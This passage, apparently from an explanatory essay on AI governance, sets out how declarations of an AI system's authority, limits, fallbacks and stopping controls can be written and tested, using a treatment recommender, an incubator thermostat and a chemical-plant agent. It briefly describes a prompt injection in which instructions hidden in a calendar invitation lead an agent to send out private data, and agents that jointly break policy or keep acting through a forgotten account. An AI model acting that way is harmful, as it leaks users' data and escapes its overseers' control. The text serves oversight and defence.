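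largest total effect = rate × time until a separate limit stops it

The incubator in the earlier example could warm the air by 6 °C in total, from 34 °C to the cut-out at 40 °C.

For **autonomous action**, the declaration should include which actions the system may take, what objective it uses to choose among them, who or what monitors it, when it must ask for help, and how people can revoke its permission. Knowing the objective helps people predict which limit the system will operate near. An agent that saves energy by reducing cooling will tend to run close to the lowest permitted flow, so engineers should test that limit most thoroughly.

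### Three declarations side by side

The first example is a system that recommends treatments for high blood pressure. The incubator thermostat follows the rule from the earlier example. The plant agent adjusts the flow of cooling water to a heat-producing chemical reactor. The flow is measured in cubic metres an hour (m³/h). The details are invented.

| Field | AI treatment recommender | Incubator thermostat | AI agent that adjusts a plant |
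|---|---|---|---|
| Action | A new prescription reaches the pharmacy | The heater turns on or off | The cooling-water flow changes |
| Relationship claimed | Decision support | Automation | Bounded autonomous action |
| Approval | A doctor chooses and signs each prescription | A nurse sets the target in advance | The operations manager approves the envelope in advance |
| No response | Nothing reaches the pharmacy, and the advice expires after 24 hours | The heater keeps following its rule | The change goes ahead |
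| Envelope | Adults who aren't pregnant and have a kidney test from the past three months | Skin targets from 35 to 37.5 °C, and air no warmer than 40 °C (both enforced) | Flow from 40 to 60 m³/h, by at most 1 every five minutes and 4 in any hour (all enforced) |
| Input failures | Detects a missing kidney test, but not a medicine the patient forgot to mention | Detects a broken probe, but not one that has come off the baby | Detects two thermometers that disagree by over 2 °C, but not two that are wrong by the same amount |
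| Fallback | The doctor uses the printed guideline | The cut-out turns off the heater, an alarm sounds and a nurse takes over | A simple controller holds the reactor at 75 °C, and the control-room operator takes over |
| Stopping | The doctor ignores the advice, or the IT desk disables the tool within five minutes | A nurse switches off the heater at once, but the hot element adds another 0.3 °C | The operator presses a button that removes the agent's access within two seconds, but the reactor takes minutes to respond |
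| Revision | The supplier proposes updates, and the hospital's medicines committee accepts them | The nurse changes the target, and the manufacturer changes the rule | Plant engineers change the limits, and the agent can't |
| Records | The advice, its inputs, the software version, and the doctor's choice and reading time | Temperatures, targets, heater use and alarms | Every change, its inputs, the predicted effect and each handover |
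| Who answers | The doctor for the prescription, the hospital for the deployment, the supplier for defects | The manufacturer for the design, the hospital for maintenance and training, the nurse for the target and the probe | The plant's owner for the deployment, the operations manager for the envelope, the supplier for defects |

The fields specific to each arrangement would read as follows:

- **The recommender** compares 14 drugs and shows three. It leaves out cost and any medicine missing from the patient's record. A doctor needs about four minutes to check its advice.
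- **The thermostat** turns the heater on below 36.3 °C and off above 36.7 °C, using one skin probe. It can warm the air by 0.1 °C a minute, and by 6 °C in total if the air starts at 34 °C.
- **The plant agent** may change the cooling flow and nothing else. It aims to use the least energy while keeping the reactor between 70 and 80 °C. A separate monitor reads its own thermometer every ten seconds. If the agent reaches a limit three times in an hour, it alerts the operator, and the simple controller takes over if nobody answers within five minutes. The shift supervisor can revoke its access at any time.

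The hourly limit on the plant agent stops small cuts from adding up quickly, which the other two limits don't. Without it, the agent could cut the flow by 1 m³/h every five minutes and go from the highest permitted flow to the lowest in about an hour and a half. With a limit of 4 in any hour, the same change takes more than four hours, so an operator has much longer to notice a bad trend.

The most valuable entries are often unflattering. If a thermostat can't detect that its probe has come off, the hospital needs to know so it can arrange another way to notice, even though the manufacturer might prefer not to write this down. It is also unfair to hold a nurse responsible for attaching the probe without explaining what a loose one can do.

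The recommender would fall under tier 0 of Pan and colleagues' scheme because it helps to choose a treatment. It may offer options but must have no way to prescribe one itself. According to its declaration, the recommender meets that condition, but someone still has to verify this.

### What if a company picks a convenient label?

Suppliers have good reasons to call a product "decision support." Under Utah's draft, an assistive tool could operate in the ordinary way, while a tool that acts before a clinician's review would need a temporary agreement with the state and regular audits. The US weapons directive and the FDA also place fewer demands on some systems that leave the decision to a person.

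A tester can check the label by removing the person and seeing whether the action still occurs:

1. Copy the deployment into a test environment with the same settings, accounts and connected systems, using a simulated patient or plant.
2. Give the function a case that would normally lead to an action.
3. Make sure nobody approves, rejects or acknowledges anything.
4. Wait longer than the longest timeout in the system.
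5. Look for the action itself, at the pharmacy's queue or the valve, and not only in the function's own log.

A tester can check a function's declaration by running it with nobody in the room. If the recommender is correctly labelled as decision support, it will issue no prescription. If it issues one after ten minutes, the label is wrong. The thermostat and the plant agent should both act, since both are declared to act without a person. This test can't distinguish automation from autonomous action, so the tester also has to examine how the function selects its response.

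The "assisted evaluation" that Feng and colleagues propose also starts without a user, but it measures whether the agent completes its task. For a safety check, a wrong action matters as much as a correct one, because an agent that opens the valve has execution authority even if it fails every task.

This test is better at disproving a label than confirming one. If a software fault releases one draft in 1,000 without approval, there is about a 90% chance that 100 test cases will all miss it. The tester therefore also needs to inspect accounts, maintenance modes and update routes, as Wu and colleagues do. The test also can't reveal whether a doctor approves everything. To check for that, the hospital has to repeat the test with the doctor back in place and include some wrong recommendations.

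A regulator could also assume the least favourable answer when a supplier leaves a field blank. MCP's default is to treat a tool without annotations as able to make destructive changes, and a hospital could likewise treat an undeclared function as acting alone and without limits. Suppliers would then gain nothing by leaving a field blank. The tests would still be necessary, because suppliers could still gain by giving false answers.

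### What if the authority changes after release?

A declaration can become false if the software changes, the hospital connects a new tool, or doctors start approving advice more quickly. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* adds that a technically unchanged system can become unsuitable for autonomous use if the patient's condition changes.

Permissions can also grow when a declaration refers to a list that someone else can change. MCP lets a server change its list of tools. If a plant's declaration permitted an agent to use "all tools on this server", the server's owner could widen the agent's authority by adding a tool that opens a relief valve. The declaration should name each permitted action, and the plant should block new actions until somebody approves them.

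Feng and colleagues would require a developer to renew an autonomy certificate whenever the agent's technical specifications or environment change, with a quicker procedure for minor updates. That is practical for software that changes every week, but somebody has to decide what counts as minor. Changing a single number, such as the maximum flow of a drug, can matter more than replacing the whole AI model. It would be safer to judge an update by which declared fields it could affect and to repeat the tests for those fields, many of which can run automatically.

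Changes in people's behaviour are harder to spot because they don't come with an update notice. The hospital can look for them by comparing the recommender's declared checking time with the time doctors spend reading. If doctors need four minutes to check a case but the log shows a typical reading time of 90 seconds, the hospital has reason to doubt that they are still checking. Some cases are simple, so short reading times don't prove carelessness, but they are a reason to test whether doctors catch deliberately wrong advice.

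The World Economic Forum's profile would record every material change as a new version and require fresh approval if scope, authority or context changes. When an organisation stops using an agent, the profile would also require it to remove the agent's credentials and reassign its tasks. Otherwise the agent could keep acting through a forgotten account after the declaration has disappeared.

### What if two accurate declarations hide a third arrangement?

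Suppose the hospital adds an AI assistant that signs routine paperwork on doctors' behalf. The recommender's declaration still states that nothing happens without a signature, and the assistant's accurately states that it signs documents. Together, the two systems can send a prescription that no doctor has seen.

Model Context Protocol describes the same problem in data security, using the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta". An agent becomes dangerous if it can read private data, read content from strangers and send messages outside. An attacker can hide instructions in a calendar invitation, for example, and the agent may follow them and send out the private data. A tool that searches email could be harmless by itself but supply one of these three abilities when a user combines it with other tools.

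The World Economic Forum therefore treats cooperating agents as one system for authorisation, and warns that agents which each follow their own rules can still break policy together. A declaration should start from the final action, such as the prescription reaching the pharmacy, and include everything that can help cause it. The test without a person should cover the same components. Testing the recommender alone would find nothing wrong, but testing it with the signing assistant would show that together they can issue a prescription without a person.

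### What if nobody enforces it?

A form can make a hospital or regulator confident without giving them any evidence. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, that would let states license companies to deliver medical care through AI. If a state didn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a two-year provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. An overworked agency could therefore license an AI that no official had examined. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa.

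The World Economic Forum acknowledges that frequent approvals can become routine and suggests exercises based on cases with known answers. The same can happen to the people who sign its profile. A risk manager with 200 profiles to approve may skim them, as a tired nurse may skim alerts.

Each important field should therefore have a test that could prove it wrong.

| What the declaration claims | How to check it | What would contradict it |
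|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens without approval | Leave every request unanswered | The action occurs |
| A barrier enforces the limits | Command a value beyond the limit, then repeat small permitted changes | The equipment accepts the value, or the changes exceed the total |
| The function detects a bad input | Disconnect a sensor, then supply a believable false reading | The function carries on where the declaration promised a fallback |
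| People can stop it in two seconds | Have an ordinary operator stop it at an unexpected moment | Stopping takes longer, or the function restarts |
| Only named people can revise it | Try to change a limit from every account, including the function's own | Another account succeeds |
| The records are complete | Ask an outsider to reconstruct one action | The outsider can't identify the approver or the software version |

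The people who run these tests shouldn't depend on the system being sold or launched. An outside body could test the most dangerous functions, as Feng and colleagues propose for their certificates, while a hospital's own engineers test the rest. Even this would be a lot of work for a hospital with hundreds of devices. The World Economic Forum lets organisations match the level of detail to the risk, so a tool that formats notes might need only a declaration of a few lines and one test.

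A declaration is more effective if the equipment can read it too. The World Economic Forum wants its profiles to develop into a machine-readable format that software can enforce while an agent runs. In the plant, the control system could let the agent change only the cooling flow, and only if the agent's software matched the version in an approved declaration. After an unapproved update, the agent would lose access until somebody had tested the new version.

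The control system still couldn't check whether the operations manager understood the envelope before signing it, or whether a doctor read the advice. It would also enforce a badly chosen limit. If the engineers had set the minimum flow at 40 m³/h and the reactor needed 45 m³/h on a hot day, the agent could pass every test in the table and still let the reactor overheat.
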